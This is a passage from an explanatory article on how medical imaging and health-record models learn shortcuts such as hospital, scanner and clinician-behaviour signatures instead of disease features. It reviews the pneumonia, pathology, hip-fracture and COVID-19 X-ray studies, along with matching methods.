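The same breakdown shows where the pooled network's score came from. About three quarters of the pairs are mixed, meaning the two patients came from different hospitals. The network scored only 0.805 and 0.733 on pairs from the same hospital, so it must have gotten about 98% of the mixed pairs right to reach 0.931 overall. The network trained only at Mount Sinai got about 89% of them right. Its training didn't reward telling the hospitals apart, so its 89% presumably reflects how much sicker the Mount Sinai patients looked, along with any other image differences that happened to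 help.

The hospital's name is also an interpretable baseline, with a single input. The pooled network is ahead of guessing by 0.431 and ahead of this baseline by 0.07. A pneumonia checklist would not normally include the hospital, so measuring the residual against one would attribute to the network all the accuracy that comes from the hospital.

### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Mount Sinai and NIH differ in many ways besides pneumonia prevalence. Their patients' average ages, for example, are 63 and 47. To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a new network on each group. The "hospital name only" column gives the results of the calculation above for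 these groups.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital name only | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the network performed equally well on internal test data and on data from Indiana. When the hospital strongly predicted pneumonia, the internal AUC rose by as much as 0.160, whichever way the team had skewed the data, but none of the gain appeared in Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the original comparison because the hospitals, scanners and network design stayed the same.

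The Indiana column also suggests that the shortcut did harm, since the network trained on the most skewed data scored 0.641 there and the one trained on balanced data scored 0.732. The first network may have learned about hospitals at the expense of learning about lungs. But Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals of the two scores (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819) overlap. Any harm beyond the well-established loss of the advantage is therefore uncertain.

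Shortcuts of this kind distort a model's probabilities as well as its rankings. On a plot of actual against predicted risk, a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. The Mount Sinai network had a slope of 0.047 at NIH, and the NIH network had one of 10.4 at Mount Sinai. Either network's percentages would have badly misled a doctor who took them literally at the other hospital. Researchers still seldom check calibration. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in just 10 of the 705 studies they reviewed.

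### How an X-ray reveals its hospital

A network can use hospital identity as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images.

One clue to an X-ray's hospital was the laterality token, a metal L or R that a technician places at the edge of the image to mark the left or right side of the body. Hospitals use tokens of different shapes and put them in different places. The network's last convolutional layer divides the image into a seven-by-seven grid. To find out what the network relied on, the team computed which hospital each region of the grid indicated by itself and drew the results as a heatmap. Heatmaps of individual X-rays highlighted the token. Other researchers later swapped tokens between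 images to test COVID-19 networks.

The same heatmaps suggest that cropping out the tokens or painting over them would achieve little. Across 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such regions. Zech and colleagues suggest that networks pick up small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images, which would leave traces throughout each image. The count may exaggerate how widespread the traces are, because each region in a deep network's last layer also draws on pixels outside its own square, so a token in the corner can influence neighbouring regions. Even so, removing one marker would probably leave other traces of the hospital in the image.

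Training at a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards and the emergency department, and a network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. The team found out why only after inspecting images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, and the archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text.

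Pneumonia was more common in portable X-rays from the wards (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%), so the department could serve as a shortcut too. But the wards supplied 28,841 of these X-rays and the emergency department only 2,235. Ranking patients by department alone gives an AUC of about 0.51, by the calculation used for the hospitals. A network can gain almost nothing from recognising a scanner perfectly, because the gain depends on how much the disease rate differs between scanners and on whether each supplies a substantial share of the patients.

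Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many recent models, also attend to the corners of images. They divide an image into square patches and use components called attention heads to set how much weight each patch gets. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) found one head in each of three transformers that favoured written annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. These heads concentrated on the corners in 62% to 88% of 200 images. In another 200 images from the NIH collection, one of the heads did so 79% of the time, and in those cases it gave the corners about 35 times as much attention as the lungs. These samples are small, and a head's attention to a corner doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on that corner.

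### Labels and missing cases

Differences in labelling may explain part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%. Zech and colleagues had no ready-made labels for Mount Sinai, so they labelled 405 radiology reports by hand and trained software to label the rest. That software counted an image as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The software used for the NIH labels was stricter, and people assigned the labels in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker. Most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients.

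The authors can't say how much each factor contributed, which they name as the study's main limitation. If the labelling rules account for much of the gap, the arithmetic doesn't change, but the shortcut is even less medical than it appears, because the network would partly be predicting which software had processed the report.

The external test in Indiana is also weak because it had only 39 positive cases, so it could detect only large drops in performance. The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other, but their lower scores in Indiana could have been due to chance. The pooled network's drop in Indiana was large enough to be significant.

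### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

Tumour slides may be even easier to trace to their source than X-rays. A laboratory preserves a piece of tissue, slices it, stains it with two dyes, haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink), and scans the result. Dye recipes, staining times and scanner settings vary between laboratories.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) examined slides of six types of cancer from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive to which hundreds of institutions have contributed. Many researchers have trained and tested networks on this archive to predict survival or mutations from the tissue's appearance, often with no outside data. Howard and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital a slide came from with an AUC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer.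 A model given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of the network's performance. After they used software to even out the colours between slides, a common remedy, the average AUC was still above 0.850 for every cancer and every method they tried.

To test the effect of staining alone, they also took 69 breast cancer slides from a single hospital and added an artificial staining artefact to 23 chosen at random. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00, which fell only to 0.934 when all the slides were converted to greyscale.

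The team compared two ways of splitting the data to measure how much published accuracy depends on such signatures. In both, they divided the slides into three parts, trained a network on two and tested it on the third, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. The usual split spreads every hospital's slides across all three parts. The alternative keeps each hospital's slides in a single part, so that no network is tested on a hospital it was trained on, and uses an optimisation method to balance the outcomes between the parts.

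Keeping the hospitals separate lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average across 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. Networks could predict 56 of these with the usual split. Of those 56, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable at all. The size of the drop varied enormously:

| Characteristic | Usual split | Hospitals kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
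| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| No progression within three years, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

The ancestry result for breast cancer is the clearest. Hospitals serve different neighbourhoods, so a network that recognises a hospital's stain can guess a patient's ancestry without detecting it in the tumour. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast cancer data where most patients had African ancestry. When its patients had European ancestry, networks trained on the usual split wrongly labelled their tissue as African more often than networks trained on the separated split. There were only three such patients, so this illustrates the effect more than it tests it.

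Networks could still detect most characteristics with an obvious basis in the tissue, including tumour grade and the main subtypes of breast cancer. They could also still detect some that pathologists struggle to see, such as TP53 mutations in several cancers, BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer, and microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. Other studies had already confirmed the BRAF and microsatellite instability predictions on outside data.

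The 0.069 isn't a pure measure of shortcut use. Howard and colleagues note that some mutations were rare, so the scores for them could have varied by chance, which may be why a few fell well below 0.5. Keeping hospitals separate can also hide a real biological association if it occurs in only one hospital's patients.

### Foundation models

Zech and Howard trained their networks for particular tasks. Developers now often start from a foundation model instead. The model converts each image into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an embedding, and the developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings. Foundation models learn from very large collections, often without diagnostic labels, but this may not teach them to ignore the hospital. An early hint came from *Biased data, biased AI*, which tested two networks with the same structure on slides that more than 140 institutions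 had contributed to the cancer archive. Features from a network trained only on images of everyday objects identified the institution 70% of the time, and features from one trained to classify cancers on the archive's own slides did so more than 86% of the time.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small patches of tissue covering five cancers and five medical centres. From the embeddings of a model called Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the centre correctly 99.3% of the time and the cancer 83% of the time. The team also looked at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar embeddings, and divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its centre. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1.

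Their classifier assigned each patch the most common cancer among its nearest neighbours, so they could check which neighbours had caused each mistake. If the centre made no difference, one in five of the neighbours that caused mistakes would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. The model had placed breast and colon tissue close together because the same laboratory had prepared them.

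Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, extended this to 20 models. On their main test set, a simple classifier could recover the centre with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00 from every one of them, but it could also separate tumour from normal tissue with an accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99. Both kinds of information are present, so they measured which is stronger when the two conflict. For each image, they took the average distance $d_{\text{tissue}}$ to the five closest images with the same kind of tissue from other centres, and the average distance $d_{\text{centre}}$ to the five closest images with the other kind of tissue from the same centre:

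$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{centre}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{centre}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}$$

If the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. A positive margin means the tissue matters more than the centre for that image, and a negative one means the opposite. The median margin was positive in 13 models and negative in seven. Virchow2 and CONCH had the highest median, 0.20, and Hibou-L had the lowest, −0.44. Even in Virchow2, the centre mattered at least as much as the tissue for 13% of images. A general model trained on ordinary photographs had a median of 0.05, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

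Grisi and colleagues also planted a shortcut by training classifiers on data in which the centre became more and more closely linked to the diagnosis. They then tested the classifiers on images where following the centre would not help. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three test sets. It was weaker, between 0.64 and 0.85, on centres or cohorts the classifiers had not seen. Foundation models therefore differ in their tendency to absorb hospital signatures, and a developer can check for it before training a classifier.

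Recognising the hospital from a chest X-ray is harder when there are many hospitals to choose from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used 18 public models on X-rays from 37 institutions. A simple classifier picked the right institution 46.6% of the time, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one. It identified the scanner's manufacturer, from 15 options, 85.7% of the time, compared with 31.9% for always guessing the most common one. Both results are well below the near-perfect scores of 2018, but the manufacturer can serve as a shortcut just as easily as the hospital.

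In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) found that a classifier could identify a brain scan's site about as well from an untrained model's embeddings as from a trained model's. The scans came from six sites, and scores ranged from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The classifier scored 0.948 using embeddings from a model trained on about 41,000 brain scans, and 0.956 using those from an identical model whose weights were still random. Rahbar then replaced the embeddings with the scans themselves, each shrunk to a cube of 12 × 12 × 12 values, too coarse to show much anatomy. The score for site was still 0.95, although the same cubes predicted the patient's sex with a score of only 0.33 and barely predicted age.

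The signature was therefore in the scans before any network processed them, and it was too coarse to come from a small marker. Adjusting the models' embeddings for age, sex and diagnosis barely reduced the scores, so differences between patients are an unlikely explanation, though Rahbar notes that unrecorded factors such as head movement might contribute.

### Removing the signature

Most of the recent evidence suggests that removing hospital signatures does not make networks less accurate at new hospitals, as it would if they depended on those signatures for real diagnostic information. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, added a small adapter to the output of pathology models and trained it to make a classifier fail at predicting the hospital from the adapted features. The hospital became much harder to identify, and disease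 classification accuracy stayed the same or improved, particularly on data from outside the training hospitals. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports a similar result at a larger scale. It penalised sensitivity to scanners and tissue preparation while training thousands of models on 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients, and both robustness and accuracy improved.

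Some foundation models may need less correction for stain and scanner differences than their embeddings suggest. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours in controlled experiments that varied the stain and the scanner. Several foundation models, including Virchow and a version of UNI, performed well across these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with different stains.

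However, removing site information can hurt performance on some tasks. Rahbar deleted the directions in the brain scan embeddings that best predicted the site. This did not hurt predictions of a single label for each person, but it did hurt segmentation, which involves outlining brain structures. At least in that model, some of the information that identified the scanner also indicated where things were in the head.

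## Patient traits and clinical decisions read from an image

A network can find shortcuts even when all its images come from one health system, because staff handle patients differently depending on how ill they seem. Suppose an 82-year-old woman falls and can't stand up. An emergency doctor notices that one leg looks shorter than the other, suspects a broken hip and orders an urgent X-ray, which a technician takes on the department's own machine. A 50-year-old man with a stiff hip waits two weeks for an X-ray at an outpatient clinic, which has a different machine. Several people have judged how likely a fracture is before either X-ray is taken, so a network that recognises the machine can use their judgement to predict a fracture without finding a break in the bone.

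Sicker patients also have more data in their medical records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with a severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients did.

### The hour of a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well a laboratory test's result and its timing predict survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in 2005 and 2006, and checked who was still alive three years later. For white blood cell counts, some patients with normal results did no better, or much worse, than patients with abnormal ones:

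| Normal count | Survived | Abnormal count | Survived (low / high count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% / 91.4% |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% / 88.8% |
| Within a day of the previous count | 78.9% | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% / 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count at 4 am, or repeat one within a day, unless they are worried about the patient. The order itself is therefore a sign of illness, even if the result is normal.

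The team repeated the analysis for 272 kinds of test. For 210 of them, they could build models that used two consecutive tests. In 174 of these, the timing or the result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and the timing was the better predictor in 118 (68%). The time between the two tests was often the most useful predictor. Timing had no such lead when the models used only one test, where the hour was the best single predictor for 104 kinds of test and the result for 106.

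The models were deliberately simple, so they don't show how much timing would add to a full medical history. Some of the effect may also be biological, since certain laboratory values vary naturally over the day, as Agniel and colleagues note. In these records, the hour and the result are separate entries, so a researcher can delete either one, whereas in an X-ray the same pixels can contain both signs of the disease and traces of how staff handled the patient.

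### Twenty variables from a hip X-ray

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined how many such traces an image contains, using 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The researchers trained their models on 17,587 of the images and tested them on 5,970. Only 3% of the images had a fracture label.

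The team tried to predict 20 variables from the image. One was fracture, and five were patient traits: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 described the hospital process, including the scanner, the department, the technician, the day of the week and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A network trained on everyday photographs converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The team condensed these to ten and used them to fit a logistic regression for each variable.

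All 20 predictions were better than guessing. The AUC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for scanner manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture. An urgent order was therefore about as easy to detect from the image as a broken bone. The team reduced every variable to two values, and the scanner model test included only the two most common models, which makes its perfect score a little less impressive.

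Fifteen of the 19 other variables were associated with fracture, so a model could use any of those 15 as a clue. The team then predicted fracture from different combinations of inputs, using only facts that staff would know when they took the image.

| Inputs | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Image | 0.78 |
| Patient traits | 0.79 |
| Hospital process | 0.89 |
| Image and patient traits | 0.86 |
| Patient traits and hospital process | 0.87 |
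| Image, patient traits and hospital process | 0.91 |

A regression that used only data on how the hospital had handled the case had an AUC 0.11 higher than the image alone. Adding the image to that regression did not improve it. If the team had recorded only patient traits, adding the image would have raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86, and they might have credited the network with finding fractures.

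### How matching works

These scores suggest, but don't prove, that the network recognised the circumstances of a fracture rather than the fracture itself. Removing the scanner's traces from the images would be difficult, so Badgeley and colleagues changed the mix of patients instead, a method called matching.

They started with the 207 fracture images in the test set. For each one, they measured how much it differed from every image without a fracture, using Gower's method, which averages the differences over all $p$ variables:

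$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} d_k(i,j)$$

For a category such as the scanner, $d_k$ is 0 if patients $i$ and $j$ have the same value and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, $d_k$ is the difference between the two patients' values divided by the range in the data.

Suppose there are five variables (sex, age, recent fall, scanner and priority), and ages span 80 years. The fracture patient is a woman of 80 who fell and had an urgent X-ray on scanner A. A woman of 76 without a fracture also fell and had an urgent X-ray on scanner A. She differs only in age, by 4/80, so her distance is 0.05 / 5, or 0.01. A man of 40 who had no fall and a routine X-ray on scanner B has a distance of (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 0.9, so the 76-year-old is the better match. The team paired each fracture with its closest available match and removed that match from the pool before matching the next fracture.

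In a well-matched test set, fractures are about equally common on every scanner, at every age, and among urgent and routine orders. A model that detects only scanner, age and urgency should therefore score about 0.5, while one that detects broken bone should still do well. The team tested the same image model on several sets without retraining it. The table also gives error rates from the 2018 preprint by Badgeley and colleagues, measured at nearly the same cut-off for each set.

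| How the team chose patients without a fracture | AUC | Fractures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 | 74% | 26% |
| At random, one per fracture | 0.77 | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all patient traits | 0.67 | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 | 74% | 63% |

Every row uses the same fracture images and changes only the comparison patients, so the network catches about three quarters of the fractures throughout. When staff had handled the comparison patients like fracture patients, the network wrongly flags most of them. Its final AUC is 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

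Some of the drop to 0.67 probably comes from the scanners rather than the patients' traits, because matching on falls and pain also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two main scanners.

### A fracture model that passed

Networks may still be able to detect broken hips without these shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues also tested a model built from X-rays taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and described in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017). Its AUC was 0.99 on a random selection of patients and still 0.99 after matching on every available variable. Gale and one of his colleagues also co-authored the re-test, so it wasn't fully independent.

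The Adelaide model had much better data for learning what a fracture looks like. It trained on about 5,500 fractures, compared with 572 in New York. A radiologist had reviewed thousands of doubtful cases, which raised the accuracy of its labels from around 95% to more than 99.9%. Software extracted the New York labels from doctors' notes, and a fracture anywhere in the image counted as positive.

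The models also received very different images. Gale and colleagues first used a small network to find the hip joint and crop the X-ray to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels around it. This kept the fine detail and removed most of the image's edges, where markers such as laterality tokens usually are. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the whole X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels. If the original is 3,000 pixels wide, a crack five pixels wide shrinks to half a pixel. They then kept only the ten combinations of image features that varied most between X-rays, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. This saved time, since the team wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one, but it favoured information about the scanner over information about the fracture.

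Finally, the Adelaide test set contained only emergency patients, so the model could not use the department as a clue, and the hospital process had weaker links to fracture there. The re-test can't separate the effects of these differences. The matching was also less demanding, because Adelaide had recorded fewer variables, and an unrecorded cue could have survived it. But such a cue would have to identify nearly every fracture to account for an AUC of 0.99, and all the process variables together reached only 0.89 in New York.

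Later testing also suggests that the Adelaide model detects fractures. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) ran it without retraining on 81 hip X-rays from Stanford and got an AUC of 0.980. Heatmaps suggested that it often used the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, part of a curve called Shenton's line that radiologists also check for breaks.

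The model still wasn't ready for use at Stanford. With the cut-off chosen in Adelaide, where it caught 95.5% of fractures, it caught only 75.0% at Stanford. Lowering the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised this to 97.4%, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to find the right value. Adelaide had only six cases with abnormal bones, but the model got three of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of cases overall. Passing a matched test is good evidence that a model detects the disease itself, but it doesn't show that the model is safe to use.

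### What the image still added

One result in the New York study seems to contradict the result from matching. Adding the image to a model that already had the patient's traits and the hospital process variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. If the network had learned nothing about fractures from the image beyond those variables, adding the image should not have improved the model.

The preprint gives a more striking figure, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged patients who really have a fracture, averaged over different cut-offs. Guessing would score about 0.03, because 3% of the images show fractures. Adding the image raised the score from 0.14 to 0.40, so it helped considerably to identify the patients at highest risk.

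Part of the gain in AUC may come from a weak baseline. The model with both patient traits and hospital process scored 0.87, less than the 0.89 for hospital process alone. The extra inputs seem to have made the regression worse, which can happen when there are few fractures to learn from. Compared with 0.89, adding the image and the patient traits gains only 0.02. The image may also have filled gaps in the records. For example, the department was missing for about a third of the X-rays, and the scanner's traces in the pixels partly indicate it.

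There is also a statistical reason why both results can be right. The 0.52 comes from a model that had only the image and whose weights suited ordinary patients, among whom the scanner is an easy clue. When the scanner is a separate input, the regression can reweight the ten image numbers to use whatever else they contain, such as signs of thin bone or, in some patients, the break itself. The matched test therefore measures what the image-only model relied on, which may be less than the image contains. Badgeley and colleagues have good grounds for calling the recorded variables the main source of that model's predictions, but this doesn't show that the images contained no other evidence of fracture.

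### When matching removes real evidence

Critics can object that matching also removes legitimate evidence. Older people have thinner bones, which break more easily and can be seen on an X-ray. Suppose a network detects only thin bone, which 60% of fracture patients and 20% of other patients have. By the calculation used for the grey border, its AUC is 0.70. After matching on age, the comparison patients are older, and perhaps 50% of them have thin bones. The AUC falls to 0.55, although the network still detects a real property of the skeleton.

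How serious this is depends on the task. To tell whether a hip is already broken, a doctor needs evidence of the break. Matching on age, scanner and urgency leaves that evidence in place, and the Adelaide model performed no worse after matching. But for a model meant to predict who will break a hip in the next ten years, thin bone is the right evidence, and a low score after matching on age would show only that the model's predictions overlap with the information age provides. Researchers would then have to decide whether a direct measure of bone is worth having when the patient's age is already on file.

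Matching also creates an unusual group of patients. In the New York study, the average age rose from 61 in the full test set to 74 in the fully matched one, and the number of scanners fell from 11 to 6. The matched AUC helps explain what a model relies on, but it doesn't predict the model's performance on a hospital's usual patients.

Matching on too few variables is a more common danger. If Badgeley and colleagues had matched only on age and sex, the AUC of 0.76 would have suggested that the network was sound. When the study appeared, age and sex were often the only details available, because the largest public X-ray collections did not record scanner settings or hospital process. Matching can reveal a model's reliance on a variable only if that variable was recorded. Researchers later used matching to test claims that recorded coughs reveal COVID-19.

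### Counting the same fact twice

If a hospital uses a model's score on its own, it may not matter whether the score reflects the bone or the scanner, as long as the hospital's practices stay the same. But most hospitals would give the score to a doctor, who already knows that the patient fell and came in by ambulance. If the score partly reflects those facts, the doctor may count them twice.

For example, suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and a recent fall multiplies the odds by four. The correct risk for a patient who fell is about 11%. Suppose a network's score also multiplies the odds by four, but only because the network recognises the scanner the hospital uses for patients who have fallen. A doctor who treats the score as new evidence multiplies by four again and estimates the risk at about 33%.

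Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with Naive Bayes, a method that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Combining the image model's score with patient traits gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that learned from both together. With hospital process included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. The losses are small, and in both cases using the score was still better than using no image. But AUC depends only on ranking, so it would not reflect most of the harm in the example, where the doctor's estimate is three times too high.

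Naive Bayes is only a stand-in for a doctor, and the evidence from real radiologists is more complicated. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists ignored the overlap between the predictions and what they already knew, but they also gave the predictions too little weight. These two errors can partly cancel out, because giving a prediction less weight reduces the double counting, but it also loses some of the prediction's new information.

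Researchers can now study the problem with data from 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays under varying conditions. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes the main design, in which 159 of them each read 60 cases and the experimenters varied whether they had AI help and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. A theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), shows that people who treat overlapping evidence as independent can make worse decisions with an informative AI prediction than without one. A hospital that wants to add a model's score to a doctor's judgement therefore needs to know how much information the score adds to what the doctor already has, which the model's AUC doesn't measure.

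### Models that follow clinicians' decisions

A model trained on whole medical records can make predictions that repeat what the doctor already suspects. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call this looking over the clinician's shoulder. To measure it, they trained deep models on data from 42.9 million admissions to American hospitals. The inputs were each patient's basic details, facts about the admission, and the charges from the first day. The charges listed the tests, drugs and procedures staff ordered, but no test results, vital signs or notes.

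The team compared these models with the ones that Rajkomar and colleagues had trained on full records in 2018:

| Outcome | Charges from the first day | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

A model given only a list of what staff did, with no measurements of the patient's body, therefore achieves most of the full-record model's improvement over chance in predicting deaths. It also outperforms the baseline used by Rajkomar and colleagues, a regression on vital signs and laboratory results that scored 0.85 and 0.86. This suggests that much of their deep model's advantage could have come from clinicians' decisions rather than unnoticed patterns in the patients' physiology.

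The comparison is only approximate, because the two studies covered different patients and hospitals. The charges stopped at midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed only half an hour of data, while the full-record models had 24 hours. This probably put the charge models at a disadvantage. But charges aren't purely a record of what doctors think, since some orders are routine and a charge for a ventilator gives a good deal of information about the patient's lungs.

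A model that depends on orders can mislead the doctor who placed them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still rate the patient as high risk because of the order. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, those orders may raise the predicted risk again. The team argues that a model should have to beat their scores before anyone claims that it can guide decisions about individual patients, but they consider predictions based on orders useful for planning beds and staff.

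Deleting the time of each test is not enough to remove these traces from a record. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that fills in results for tests nobody ordered, so that every patient has values for the same 39 measurements. The paper acknowledges that the completed data still partly reveal which tests doctors chose, and it uses control analyses to measure how much this contributes to the predictions.

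## COVID-19 X-ray models and datasets where source equals diagnosis

Matching can remove the hospital's effect from a comparison only if the same hospital supplied both sick and healthy patients. The datasets used for the first COVID-19 X-ray models rarely met that condition, because the positive images came from one collection and the negative images from others.

### How developers assembled the data

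In early 2020, PCR tests were often scarce or slow, and researchers hoped that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays instead. They had few COVID-19 X-rays to train on, so many used a public GitHub repository that collected them from websites and figures in medical papers. For negative images, they used large archives from before the pandemic, such as ChestX-ray14.

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes several of these combinations. One team used 50 COVID-19 images from GitHub and 50 healthy ones from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, and reported an accuracy of 98%. A network could have done well on these images by telling young children from adults. An early version of COVID-Net, one of the best-known models, used 183 COVID-19 images and more than 13,000 others, and reached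 an accuracy of 92%.

Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* that early papers commonly claimed more than 95% on whatever measure they used. These scores looked better than radiologists' performance. In one study, four radiologists detected 55% of cases in the first two days after diagnosis and 79% after more than 11 days. Pedrosa and colleagues grant the usual argument that a network could beat radiologists by learning features they don't assess.

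A simpler explanation is the source of the images. In the 2018 pneumonia study, predicting pneumonia from the hospital's name alone gave an AUC of 0.861. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, the same calculation gives 1.0, so a model can score perfectly by recognising the source, without any information about the lungs.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call the overlap between source and diagnosis near worst-case confounding. They point out that developers had built datasets in the same way for COVID-19 on CT scans and for other diseases. A common remedy is to train a network to produce features that carry no information about the source, but when source and diagnosis coincide, this also removes all information about the diagnosis.

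### X-rays without lungs

In April 2020, Maguolo and Nanni measured how much a network could learn from the edges of the images alone. They resized each X-ray so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then blacked out a 300 × 300 square in the middle, which hid most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet, an older and fairly simple convolutional network, to identify whether each image came from ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, the children's X-rays or the GitHub repository, which then had 144 frontal images.

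The AUC for distinguishing GitHub images was 0.928 against ChestX-ray14, 0.987 against CheXpert and 0.993 against the children's X-rays. Using smaller squares or evening out the images' contrast and proportions made little difference. The AUC never fell below 0.92 for any pair of collections.

A COVID-19 model trained on such a combination could therefore score above 0.9 with the lungs almost entirely hidden. A little lung remains visible around the square in some images, but the square also hides any traces of the source in the centre, so Maguolo and Nanni treat their figures as a minimum. They recommend that every study using the GitHub images also report how well a model does by detecting the source. That baseline would have accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, as the hospital's name did in the pneumonia study.

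To find a fairer test, they again hid the lungs, trained the network to separate COVID-19 from everything else using two of the three negative collections, and tested it on the third. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 when they held out ChestX-ray14, 0.62 for CheXpert, and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the children's X-rays.

The network labelled nearly every test image as COVID-19. It had apparently learned to recognise two negative collections from its training data and to treat anything else as positive. The children's X-rays resembled those collections even less than the GitHub images did, which would explain a score worse than guessing. Shortcuts help a model less when researchers leave out a whole source than when they split the data randomly, but when collections differ this much, the result depends heavily on which source they leave out.

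### Half the performance lost at new hospitals

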